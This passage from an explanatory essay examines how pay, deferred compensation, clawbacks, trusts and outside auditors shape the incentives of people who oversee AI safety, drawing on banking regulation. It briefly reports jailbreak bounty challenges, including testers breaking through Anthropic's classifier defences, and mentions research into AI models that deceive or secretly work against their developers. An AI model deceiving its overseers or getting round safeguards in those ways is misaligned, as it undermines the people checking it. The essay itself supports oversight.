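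Some labelers might lie even if it earned them nothing, because they want to change the model. Suppose a developer averages ratings of how cautious a model should be, from 0 to 10. A labeler who wants a 6 and expects the others to say 4 could answer 10 to bring the average as close to 6 as possible. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that payments are often an impractical way to prevent this and proposes a training method that limits what labelers can gain by exaggerating. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained this way may be a worse match for what people want.

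### Hourly pay

A labeler paid by the hour earns as much for six minutes spent rejecting a bad label as for six minutes spent confirming three good ones. This removes the direct reward for rushing, but also the reason to work quickly, so firms that pay by the hour often set deadlines or track output. If a firm drops the slowest tenth of its workers each month, hourly pay pushes everyone to hurry almost as much as a piece rate would.

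Many of the jobs described above, including those at GlobalLogic and on the Musen project, already pay by the hour, but their workers still worried about losing them. Hourly pay would encourage honesty more if firms also guaranteed a minimum number of hours, told workers why they were being removed and let them appeal. A three-month guarantee would cost little compared with the $400 an hour that developers pay some lawyers. A firm could still dismiss a worker for cheating, but it would need evidence beyond her disagreement with the majority.

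### Bug bounties

A *bug bounty* is a reward for finding and reporting a flaw in a company's product. Software companies offered bug bounties long before AI companies did. A bounty gives an outsider the opposite incentive from owning shares, because she earns money only if she finds a flaw.

The company usually decides what counts as a flaw. When OpenAI started its bounty program in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, saying they were not separate bugs it could fix one at a time. In 2025, it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that made a model answer all ten questions in a test of biological and chemical safety. It would pay smaller sums for partial successes at its discretion.

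A clear target like this prevents many arguments about payment, but it also directs testers toward the danger the company has already thought of. A tester who found that the model encouraged delusions in lonely users might have discovered a more common harm and earned nothing.

Bounties also transfer risk to the tester. If she has a 5% chance of winning $25,000 and spends 60 hours trying, she earns an average of about $21 an hour, the top of the pay range at GlobalLogic, but she has a 95% chance of earning nothing. People who need a regular income will tend to choose other work, and those who remain have a reason to stop as soon as a model looks hard to break.

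A bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a protected version of Claude for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. When Anthropic invited the public to attack an updated version in February 2025, four people got through every level of the challenge within a week.

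Testers paid only for the flaws they find also have a reason to exaggerate them, so somebody has to check their claims. At an AI company, that person may own shares, like other salaried evaluators, and so have a reason to play the flaws down. A company could reduce both biases by paying testers a modest hourly rate as well as a bounty, and by paying an outside panel a fixed fee to judge disputed reports.

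### Secrecy and legal protection

Katya didn't know whose model she was training, so she could have reported anything alarming only to Mercor. Mercor would then have decided whether to pass the unwelcome message to its customer. Katya asked to use a false name in the press because she feared retaliation.

Confidentiality terms can cover more than the work itself. In February 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union complained that GlobalLogic had illegally silenced raters who discussed their pay. According to Fortune (2025), the firm introduced a policy on "social spaces" after a team leader circulated a union survey about pay and conditions.

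US labor law protects employees who discuss pay and conditions with one another, but not independent contractors. Koo (2026) reports in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* that a lawsuit filed in May 2026 accuses Mercor of wrongly treating more than 30,000 workers as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. The outcome could therefore affect how safely such workers can complain, as well as what they earn. The European Union's whistleblower directive also covers self-employed people, but only when they report breaches of certain laws.

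Freelance red-teamers also often sign confidentiality agreements. The one for OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty covered all prompts, answers and findings. Keeping a working jailbreak secret makes sense because publishing it could help someone make a weapon, but there is much less reason to hide that it exists or that the company has known about it for six months. An agreement could keep the method secret but let the tester announce, after a fixed period such as 90 days, that she had reported a serious flaw and whether the company had fixed it.

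Testers who work without an invitation take a greater risk. They try to make a model misbehave, which companies' terms of service usually forbid, and an automated system may suspend their accounts. US law also restricts unauthorized access to computers and the circumvention of technical locks on copyrighted works. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the computer access law, but companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether the policy covers testing for bias or dangerous advice. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption from the rules on technical locks for research into the trustworthiness of AI.

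*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules or suspend their accounts. Because a company might decide that its critics are not acting in good faith, the paper suggests letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers, or giving researchers a fair way to appeal.

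## Whether deferred pay and clawbacks make overseers more careful

A labeler usually gets her money long before anyone can tell whether her ratings made a model safer. Much the same is true of an evaluator who sells her shares a few months after a launch. A company could instead defer part of its overseers' pay for years, and cancel or recover it if they turn out to have hidden something serious.

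Most proposals for deferred pay and clawbacks come from banking. Bebchuk (2012), in *Testimony of Professor Lucian A. Bebchuk*, told a US Senate subcommittee that bank executives before 2008 could collect large sums for results that later reversed. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers could not recover the bonuses they had paid on profits that vanished in 2008, because their pay arrangements included no clawbacks.

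### Longer waits to sell shares

Having to wait to sell shares can reverse an evaluator's incentives. If she can sell after a year, she faces the same choice as the evaluator in the earlier example, who had $2 million in shares, a 30% chance of delaying a flawed model by warning about it, and an expected loss of $90,000 from doing so.

Suppose instead that she can't sell for five years. By then the share price may have recovered most of what it lost in the delay and be only 5% lower. A scandal that would halve the price has also had more time to break. If the chance of one is 10% a year, the chance over five years is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

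| Effect on the evaluator | She can sell after one year | She can sell after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price from a delay | 20% | 5% |
| Expected fall from a scandal if she stays silent | 5% | 20.5% |
| Average gain or loss from warning | −$90,000 | +$93,000 |

She now makes money by warning, which is the best argument for keeping equity and changing its terms. But the argument holds only if shareholders eventually pay for the harm. If the flaw would hurt strangers who never trace it to the company, she still loses $30,000 by warning and nothing by staying silent, however long she waits.

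Bebchuk and the law professor Jesse Fried designed limits on when executives could sell the shares they are paid. Each year's shares would belong to an executive as soon as she had finished the year's work, even if she resigned the next day. She could sell none of them for two years, then a fifth of them after each further year. Because a long-serving executive could still build up many saleable shares, she could sell no more than 10% of them in any year.

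An Anthropic founder with $20 billion in saleable stock could still sell $2 billion in the first year under the 10% limit. Anthropic's own limits on staff are looser and may let them sell almost half their stock within months of the flotation.

A stricter proposal, which the Cato Institute attributes to Sanjai Bhagat and Roberta Romano, would make executives keep their shares until they retire. Bebchuk objects that this gives executives a reason to leave, especially those who have served longest and done best. An experienced evaluator with $10 million she couldn't access until she resigned would have the same reason to leave.

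Holding periods also fail if people can insure their shares. An executive whose shares trade at $100 might buy a put option, which is a right to sell at that price. If the shares fall to $60, the option makes up the $40 loss, so she has no reason to fear the fall. Bebchuk would ban such trades for executives.

### Pay that behaves like debt

An executive who keeps her shares for life may still take too much risk with other people's money. In *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2009), Bebchuk and Spamann argue that bank executives' shares amounted to bets with borrowed money, and that reforms tying executives more closely to shareholders did not address this problem.

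Imagine a bank with $100 in assets, $90 of which it owes to depositors and bondholders. It considers a gamble with an even chance of gaining $20 or losing $30. On average the gamble loses $5. But the shareholders' $10 becomes $30 if the bank wins and nothing if it loses, so they gain $5 on average, while the creditors lose $10. An executive with 1% of the shares would want to take the gamble, unless she also held 1% of the debt.

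Bebchuk therefore suggests paying bank executives a fixed percentage of the combined value of the bank's shares and bonds. Pay could also depend on the price of insurance against the bank's default, which rises when the bank looks riskier.

Pensions and deferred cash can have a similar effect, because a manager who is owed money by her company is one of its creditors. *Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) compares this kind of pay with a bonus for avoiding bankruptcy. As Knowledge at Wharton explains, a manager loses the whole bonus whether the creditors of a bankrupt firm recover 80 cents on the dollar or 10. Once bankruptcy looks likely, the bonus gives her little reason to limit the damage. A manager who is owed a pension or deferred cash still has a reason to, because she recovers more if the other creditors do.

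Paying a manager in both shares and debt also changes her incentives as the company's condition changes. If she has $5 million of each and the company booms, her shares may grow to $20 million and give her a reason to pursue growth. If the company nears collapse, her shares may be worth $200,000, and protecting the debt becomes her main concern. After its government rescue, the insurer AIG based 80% of the value of a new bonus on its junior debt and 20% on its shares.

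This kind of pay was common long before the crisis. *Pay Me Later*, a study of 237 large companies, found that chief executives' incentives shifted from equity toward debt as they aged.

Banks whose chief executives held more inside debt (pensions and deferred pay owed to them by the bank) did better in the financial crisis. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2010), in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, studied 371 US banks and bank holding companies. At the end of 2008, the average estimated chance of default within a year was 3.21%. A one standard deviation increase in the ratio of inside debt to equity, measured two years earlier, was associated with a 1.05 percentage point lower chance of default.

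Cautious banks may simply choose cautious chief executives and pay them in pensions. In 2006, government examiners had already given better ratings to banks with more inside debt. Bennett and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of pay using differences in inside debt due to chief executives' ages and state income taxes, and they still found the link. But age is a doubtful choice, because older people may be more careful however they are paid.

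*Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (van Bekkum, 2016), a similar study of 319 US banks, found that banks lost less share value when their top managers had more inside debt. Those banks also had fewer bad property loans and relied less on short-term borrowing, but their caution meant slower growth before the crisis.

Managers can sometimes escape the risk that deferred pay is meant to impose on them. *Abandon Ship* (Cambrea, Colonnello and colleagues, 2016) covers 1,740 US companies outside finance. The returns on chief executives' deferred pay usually rose and fell with the company's shares, but much less so when the company was in distress. Where the link weakened most, distressed companies took more risk and lenders demanded higher interest. The likely explanation is that executives moved their own money somewhere safer and then took more risk with other people's, though companies don't publish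 how executives invest deferred pay. An employer that wants deferred pay to discourage risk has to control how it is invested.

Inside debt suits banks better than AI companies. Edmans and Liu's model favors equity at young, growing firms. More importantly, a bank's gambles hurt its creditors first, whereas most people an AI model might hurt aren't creditors of the company that made it. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, and its shareholders would have to lose nearly all of that before its creditors lost much. Deferred cash would therefore make an evaluator worry about her employer going bankrupt, but harm from a model would cause that only if it were enormous and a court made the company pay for it.

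### Bank pay rules

In 2009, G20 leaders promised "strong international compensation standards" for banks, according to Bebchuk's *How to fix bankers' pay* (2010). That year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, published principles and standards suggesting that banks defer 40% to 60% of senior executives' bonuses for at least three years. The Board also said that staff who control risk should have real authority, and that their pay should not depend on the business areas they oversee.

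An AI company could fully comply with the wording of the rule about risk staff while changing almost nothing. At a bank with a dozen businesses, a risk officer who watches the bond traders can own the bank's shares without her wealth depending much on bonds, but if a company sells little except its AI models, the value of an evaluator's shares depends on the models she checks. The rule's purpose supports paying the evaluator in cash, though its wording doesn't require it.

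UK rules were stricter than the international minimum until October 2025, when regulators cut the longest wait for a full bonus from eight years to four. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) adds that the most senior bankers can now receive the first part after one year instead of three. Regulators wanted to make UK banks more competitive and thought four years would still give banks enough time to spot problems.

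According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), 70% of bad outcomes from risk-taking in recent years came to light within four years, but less than half did within three. These figures can't include problems that nobody has found yet.

The 70% figure also makes the new rule look stronger than it is, because banks pay out much of the money before the four years are up. If a senior banker earns a £1 million bonus, her bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, or £468,000. If it pays that in four equal yearly parts and a problem is discovered after three and a half years, it can cancel only the last £117,000. Under the old rules, the bank would have deferred £600,000. If it paid that in equal yearly parts from the third year to the seventh, it could still cancel £480,000 at the same point.

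The bank can also recover some money it has already paid, cut unpaid bonuses from other years, and consider cutting the pay of more senior managers. Regulators expect it to freeze payments to anyone under investigation.

Copying the UK's definition of who is covered would be a mistake. Regulators expect banks to consider including the best-paid 0.3% of staff, along with others whose work materially affects risk. At Anthropic, which has 5,300 employees, 0.3% is 16 people. Those 16 would probably include few evaluators, so an AI company would have to choose people mainly by role.

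Long delays in paying bonuses led banks to move pay into salaries, which they can't easily cut after a failure. This shift weakens the rules for traders, and regulators wanted to reverse it. For AI evaluators, though, a bigger salary and a smaller bonus is close to what Scholl proposed.

Risk staff also need standing within the bank. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored 74 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. The score depended partly on whether the chief risk officer was one of the five best-paid executives and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. Between 2000 and 2008, banks took less risk when their scores were higher, even after adjustments for size, governance, the chief executive's incentives and lasting differences between banks.

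The score combines pay with rank and authority, so it can't show that higher pay made risk officers more effective. But colleagues may judge how much an employer values someone by how much that person is paid. An AI company that switched its evaluators to cash pay and cut their total pay could lose some of the benefit of the change by lowering their status.

Bebchuk thinks governments should regulate how bankers' pay is structured, but not how pay is structured in other industries, because bank shareholders collect the gains from risk while the government, which guarantees deposits, bears part of the losses. Governments don't guarantee AI companies' debts in the same way. But if the public would bear most of the losses from an AI disaster, his reasoning applies to AI companies too.

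### The US clawback rule

Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required every listed company to have a clawback policy, and the requirement now applies to Anthropic. An accounting restatement, large or small, triggers the policy. The company must then recover the excess pay even from executives who did nothing wrong, as JD Supra's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules* explains. The policy covers the three financial years before the restatement, according to Mondaq's *SEC adopts final rules on compensation clawbacks*.

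If an executive received a $5 million bonus based on a reported profit, and the corrected profit would have earned her $3 million, she must return $2 million. The company doesn't have to prove that she knew about the error, which avoids years of argument about her state of mind.

An AI safety failure would trigger the rule only if the company also had to restate its past accounts, perhaps because it had hidden a cost it already knew about. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, that alone would not make the developer's past accounts incorrect.

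The rule also misses most of the people and pay in question. It covers only executive officers, not ordinary evaluators, and only pay that depends on financial results, including the share price. It probably wouldn't cover the Amodeis' RSUs, because those vest as long as the two stay at Anthropic.

A clawback with a narrow trigger can shift bad behavior to actions it doesn't cover. An executive who fears a restatement can still reach a profit target by cutting research spending, which doesn't require correcting the accounts later. An AI executive who would lose pay over a failed safety test could likewise make sure nobody ran it.

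Companies can voluntarily adopt broader clawbacks, but outsiders need to see the terms. Thomson Reuters' *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures* lists clawbacks among the subjects of the pay disclosure rules the SEC is reviewing. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026) reports that the resulting proposal would leave the largest listed companies' disclosures unchanged for now, though the SEC's chairman called the proposal one of the "first steps".

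### How long to wait

Deferring pay for longer gives harm more time to surface, but it also leaves an employee with more unpaid money to lose. Suppose a company defers $100,000 of an overseer's pay each year, and hidden harm has a 10% chance of surfacing in any year.

| Delay before payment | Chance that harm surfaces first | Most she can have unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | $100,000 |
| 3 years | 27% | $300,000 |
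| 5 years | 41% | $500,000 |
| 10 years | 65% | $1,000,000 |

Paying in instalments doesn't avoid the trade-off. If the company pays each award in five equal yearly parts, the most it can owe her at any time falls to $300,000. But harm then surfaces before the average dollar is paid only 26% of the time, so the result for both of them is roughly the same as with a single payment after three years.

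If the overseer forfeits unpaid money by resigning, the five-year delay means that leaving in protest would cost her $500,000. Bebchuk solves this by separating ownership from payment. The money is hers once she has earned it, and she collects it on the same date whether she stays or leaves.

The company could still threaten to cancel an overseer's deferred pay, as OpenAI once threatened departing employees' vested equity in its exit agreements. To prevent that, the company could hand the money to an outside trustee and let an independent panel decide whether to cancel it. The contract should list the grounds for cancellation, such as falsifying or hiding test results, and state that public criticism is not one of them.

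The amount at risk has to be large compared with what an evaluator would lose by giving a warning. Suppose she is sure that a flaw is real but stays silent. There is a 41% chance that the harm surfaces within five years, and a 50% chance that the panel can then prove she knew. If the panel can cancel only one year's award, her expected penalty is $20,500, far below the $120,000 that warning would cost her through her shares. If it can cancel all $500,000, the expected penalty is $102,500, which nearly offsets her incentive to stay silent.

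Deferred cash would do better than deferred shares here. One reader of *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* worried that people paid entirely up front no longer have a stake in the outcome. Deferred cash keeps that stake without giving the evaluator a reason to want a higher share price. Without shares, she loses nothing when a warning lowers the price, so the $102,500 penalty for silence becomes a net incentive to speak.

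### When the threat of losing pay encourages silence

Cancelling deferred pay whenever harm surfaces can make people hide the harm. Suppose an evaluator approves a model in good faith and finds a serious flaw two years later. She will lose her unpaid $500,000 if she reports the flaw, but may collect all of it if she says nothing.

Sharing the penalty makes this worse. In 2016, US regulators proposed putting senior bankers' deferred bonuses into a fund that the bankers would forfeit if their bank failed or broke the rules, but they never finalized the proposal. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that it would have given bankers a reason to police one another. That seems right while the harm can still be prevented, but once it has happened, everyone with money in the fund has a reason to help conceal it.

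A company should therefore cancel an evaluator's pay if she concealed something, but not if she made an honest mistake or voluntarily reported one late. This is less simple than the US rule, which ignores fault. An executive who returns an undeserved bonus is no worse off than if the accounts had been right, but an evaluator who loses $500,000 over an honest error is punished for a risk that comes with the job.

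### Why no clawback can match a catastrophe

An employer can't take back more than it has paid. If an evaluator has $500,000 at stake and a release has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, her expected loss is $500, whether the disaster would kill ten people or ten million. To make her weigh a $1 trillion disaster at its full cost, a contract would have to make her liable for $1 trillion, which she could never pay.

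The reader who worried about paying people up front also suggested reviving a rule that made bankers personally liable when their banks failed. Until the 1930s, many shareholders in failed US banks could lose more than their investment, typically up to the face value of their shares on top of it. Doubling an AI founder's potential loss from $20 billion to $40 billion would give him more reason to be careful, but he would lose the same $40 billion in a $100 billion disaster as in one a hundred times worse.

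The worst disasters might also leave no court to enforce a clawback and no company to receive the money. Deferred pay is better suited to moderate harm that happens often enough for people to have seen colleagues lose money over it. For rare and enormous risks, a company needs someone with the authority to refuse a release, regardless of how people are paid.

### Pay that depends on AI going well

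One of Scholl's readers proposed "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that was safe and massively improved people's lives. Whether the condition is about the company or the world matters a great deal.

Suppose an evaluator could receive $10 million. If her company releases its model now, there is an 80% chance that AI goes well. If her warning delays the release, that chance rises to 90%, but there is a 30% chance that a rival overtakes the company and its windfall equity pays nothing. Under the company version, warning lowers her chance of being paid from 80% to 63% (0.9 × 0.7), which reduces her expected pay by $1.7 million. Under the world version, warning raises her expected pay by $1 million.

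The world version gives her the right incentive, but these numbers exaggerate its strength. One evaluator will rarely change the world's prospects by ten percentage points. A warning that improved them by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $100 to her. She might also wait decades for the money, and somebody would have to decide whether the world had improved enough. Like a bonus for avoiding bankruptcy, windfall equity would pay her the same after a modest failure as after a terrible one.

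Pay tied to measures of safety can reward people sooner than deferred pay can. But they may improve the measure and neglect safety itself, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers paid for test scores. If a company pays each member of a team $50,000 for a year without a serious incident, they all have a reason to classify a borderline incident as minor. A bonus for finding flaws instead rewards people for exaggerating them.

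The UK's bank rules offer a more promising version. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives each bank a list of problems to fix, and the bank must consider progress on them when it sets the responsible managers' bonuses. The managers don't choose the targets or judge their own progress. Some banks warned of a "tick-list" mentality, in which managers do what is on the list and little else. An AI company could let outside evaluators write such a list after each assessment and judge whether its leaders had dealt with it. The evaluators should be rewarded for accuracy, as the Gujarat auditors were, because the leaders' bonuses would depend on their findings.

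### Cash awards for whistleblowers

Whistleblowing costs employees more if they expect to lose deferred pay for it. Rose and colleagues' experiment with restricted stock suggests that a large enough reward for whistleblowing can overcome this deterrent.

Suppose an evaluator has $500,000 in unpaid deferred compensation and expects to forfeit it if she reports her employer to a regulator. If she has a 25% chance of receiving an award, the award must be $2 million for her to break even on average, and more if she also expects to lose her job. Protecting her deferred pay would cost less than offering an award that large.

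The SEC pays whistleblowers a percentage of the penalties it collects, so they can earn more by waiting while an offence gets worse. At 20%, a report that leads to a $10 million penalty earns $2 million. If the company carries on for another year and the penalty grows to $50 million, the same report earns $10 million. The fear that a colleague will report first limits the temptation to wait, and an AI regulator could reduce it further by offering a sum that doesn't depend on the penalty and shrinks with each month an employee delays.

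An award program also needs an offence that officials can prove. Experts may disagree for years about a prediction that a model is dangerous, but officials can use records to confirm that a company told the regulator a model had passed a test it failed. If the law required AI companies to report their safety tests accurately, a whistleblower could collect an award for exposing a false report before the model had hurt anyone.

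## Whether boards, trusts and outside evaluators stay independent

An overseer whose pay is deferred still has money that depends on the company. The last of the four answers to the conflict is to give oversight to people whose money doesn't depend on it. These overseers have no financial stake to offset, so nobody has to design a penalty as large as the harm from a catastrophe.

### The case for outside auditors

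In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the whole industry. AI companies keep much of the evidence about their models' safety secret, often for good reasons. Details of a safeguard could help an attacker get around it, and details of training could help a rival. The public therefore can't check the companies' claims, and Brundage and colleagues think it has good reason not to take them on trust. They want independent experts to study the secret evidence and publish their conclusions, as auditors do with company accounts.

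Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to AI companies. They also propose standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a cooling-off period for anyone moving between auditing and the industry in either direction. An auditor who is about to join a company may go easy on it, and a former employee who becomes an auditor may have to judge her own past work. They call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

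An auditor with no conflict of interest can still be lazy or lack the necessary expertise. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a nonprofit body that would oversee auditors using government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation.

Independence also does little good without access. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, and the best current audits reach only the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which isn't yet feasible. Until then, even an independent auditor has to rely partly on what the company chooses to show her.

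Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would gain influence if companies adopted the proposal. That is a conflict of interest too, but readers can see it because the paper lists every contributor's employer.

### Rules for financial auditors

US law already deals with similar problems in accounting. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stops audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a top finance job at the client within a year, the firm generally can't continue as its auditor.

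The law also moved the power to choose the auditor and control its fee from managers to the audit committee, whose members must be independent directors. These directors can't accept consulting fees from the company, but unlike the auditors, they can own its shares.

The company still pays for its own audit, as the factories in Gujarat and the bond issuers did. US rules set no fixed limit on how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards once a listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. Many AI evaluators would struggle to stay below a similar threshold. If a testing firm earns $10 million a year and $6 million comes from one developer, losing that developer could mean dismissing more than half its staff.

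None of these rules applies to AI safety evaluations, so Anthropic could legally let a product manager choose who evaluates its models, even though an independent committee must choose the accountants who audit its revenue.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust separates power from money more sharply than an audit committee does, because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* provides for five trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, explains that the trust would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board.

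Anthropic says sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who wants another term depends more on her fellow trustees than on the founders. But the consultation lets the company argue against a candidate it expects to be difficult.

A trustee without shares could still have something to gain. If she runs a charity, she might hope for a donation from one of the founders, who have pledged to give away most of their stock. If executives set her fee each year, she would depend on them much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the factories. An outside body could remove that dependence by fixing her fee for the whole term.

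Anthropic's trust has no direct power to stop a release. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, but Anthropic states in its prospectus that these shares carry no votes on general shareholder matters. To stop a dangerous model, the trustees would have to hear about it, then persuade the directors they had elected to overrule the chief executive, or replace them with directors who would. The company might release the model before the trustees could do this.

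The trust may not have a majority on the board even though it has the right to elect one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October, before the company listed. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three, leaving one empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director elected by investors. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so he would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had opposed the other three over a release.

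The founders vote their special share through a company called Founder LLC, whose seven members decide by majority. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of them can therefore control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. They can't use that vote to choose the trust's directors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The filing also creates a class of shares that gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on limited matters.

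The people who can overrule the trust would also lose the most from a delay. If the trust's directors held back a model and the share price fell 20% from the offer price, the founders and employees would together lose about $74 billion, while the trustees would lose nothing. Many employees joined Anthropic because they care about safety, and some would probably side with the trust anyway. But at OpenAI in 2023, the great majority of the staff sided with their chief executive against directors who had no equity.

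*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The prospectus has since made the voting rights clearer, but we can't tell from it whether trustees would use those rights against founders they know and admire.

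Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Trustees who are good at choosing directors may be unable to tell whether a test result is alarming, so they would need advice from evaluators they can trust.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's foundation has more direct power over safety. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. The company's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions.

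The committee can therefore stop a model without replacing anybody, which Anthropic's trust can't do. However, at the time of the restructuring, all of the foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, except for the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. A director on both boards has to check decisions she may have helped make.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has money at stake. At the end of 2025, a 10% fall in the value of its OpenAI equity would have left it with about $14 billion less for charitable work.

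Formal authority may also give overseers less power than it seems to. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days. A committee that halted a major release would need the support of staff and investors, or at least enough public backing to withstand their opposition.

The committee could be strengthened by a recent agreement under which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings and that Transluce can take complaints directly to it. The committee would then have evidence from people OpenAI doesn't pay, as well as from managers with shares. But outsiders would see only the public version of the report, so they would struggle to tell whether the committee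 had ignored a warning.

### METR's donors

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its finances matter. Its money comes mainly from donations, with a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

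AI companies give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they charge for the use of their models. METR needs some of these to test the models, but it also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, which is closer to a subsidy. If the tokens for this other work would cost $5 million a year at the normal price, a company that withdrew them could leave METR $5 million a year short. METR could avoid this by paying for all the tokens it doesn't use for testing.

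Some critics think METR still depends on AI companies indirectly, through its donors. Bass (2026), in a post calling for a congressional investigation, claimed that METR can't afford to harm Anthropic because its funding depends on Anthropic's share price. He pointed to Good Ventures, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which he said held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock. Bass doesn't show that METR's funding depends on that stock. METR doesn't name Good Ventures as a donor, though it doesn't name all its donors.

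Two of METR's funding sources have ties to Anthropic investors. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR money. Eric Schmidt, who also invested in that round, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another METR donor. If they kept their shares, part of METR's support comes from people who gain when Anthropic's value rises. METR's rule about employees also doesn't mention former employees, who may own just as many shares.

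How much this matters depends on what donors do when they lose money. Suppose a donor with $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock gives METR $10 million a year. METR publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 4%, and the donor cuts every grant by 4%. METR would lose $400,000, as much as one in-house evaluator with $10 million in shares would lose. But METR's loss would be spread over the whole organization, and no one's salary would have to change.

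A donor who took offense and withdrew the entire grant would be a bigger threat. But a donor who funds METR to look for dangers is less likely to punish it for finding one, and METR has many other donors.

Bass also argued that METR and related organizations benefit from public fear of AI. That would give METR a reason to exaggerate the danger, whereas a donor's shares would give it a reason to play the danger down. Since either finding would fit his theory, METR's published reports can't refute it. An evaluator with different donors could provide a fairer test by assessing the same models without seeing METR's results. If METR were consistently more lenient toward Anthropic's models than OpenAI's, and the other evaluator weren't, that would be evidence of bias.

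### Evaluators with other business

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially. But it is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Stanciuc also reports that Anthropic acknowledged when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better.

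Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it could easily afford to lose the fee. Its other dealings with Anthropic are more worrying. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, the finding could hurt their colleagues' sales. US rules bar audit firms from most business partnerships like this with the companies they audit.

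Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, also offers a product called Watcher. An AI company that used Watcher and was evaluated by Apollo could reward a favorable report by buying more of the product or commissioning more evaluations. A conflict register, a public list of such relationships, would let readers take them into account. Banning evaluators from selling products to companies they evaluate would go further, but might leave a small organization short of money.

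Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has the clearest commercial tie of OpenAI's four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. At that price, an employee with 0.1% of Goodfire would have held a stake worth about $5 million. She may hope for another offer from OpenAI or another developer, so she has a reason to stay on good terms with them even though she owns none of their shares.

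Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work can still make models safer. An adviser's independence matters less to an engineer who wants to fix a model than to a member of the public who wants to know whether it is safe.

### What embedded evaluators can publish

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with some of an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model come too late. For example, they couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because it arose much earlier in development.

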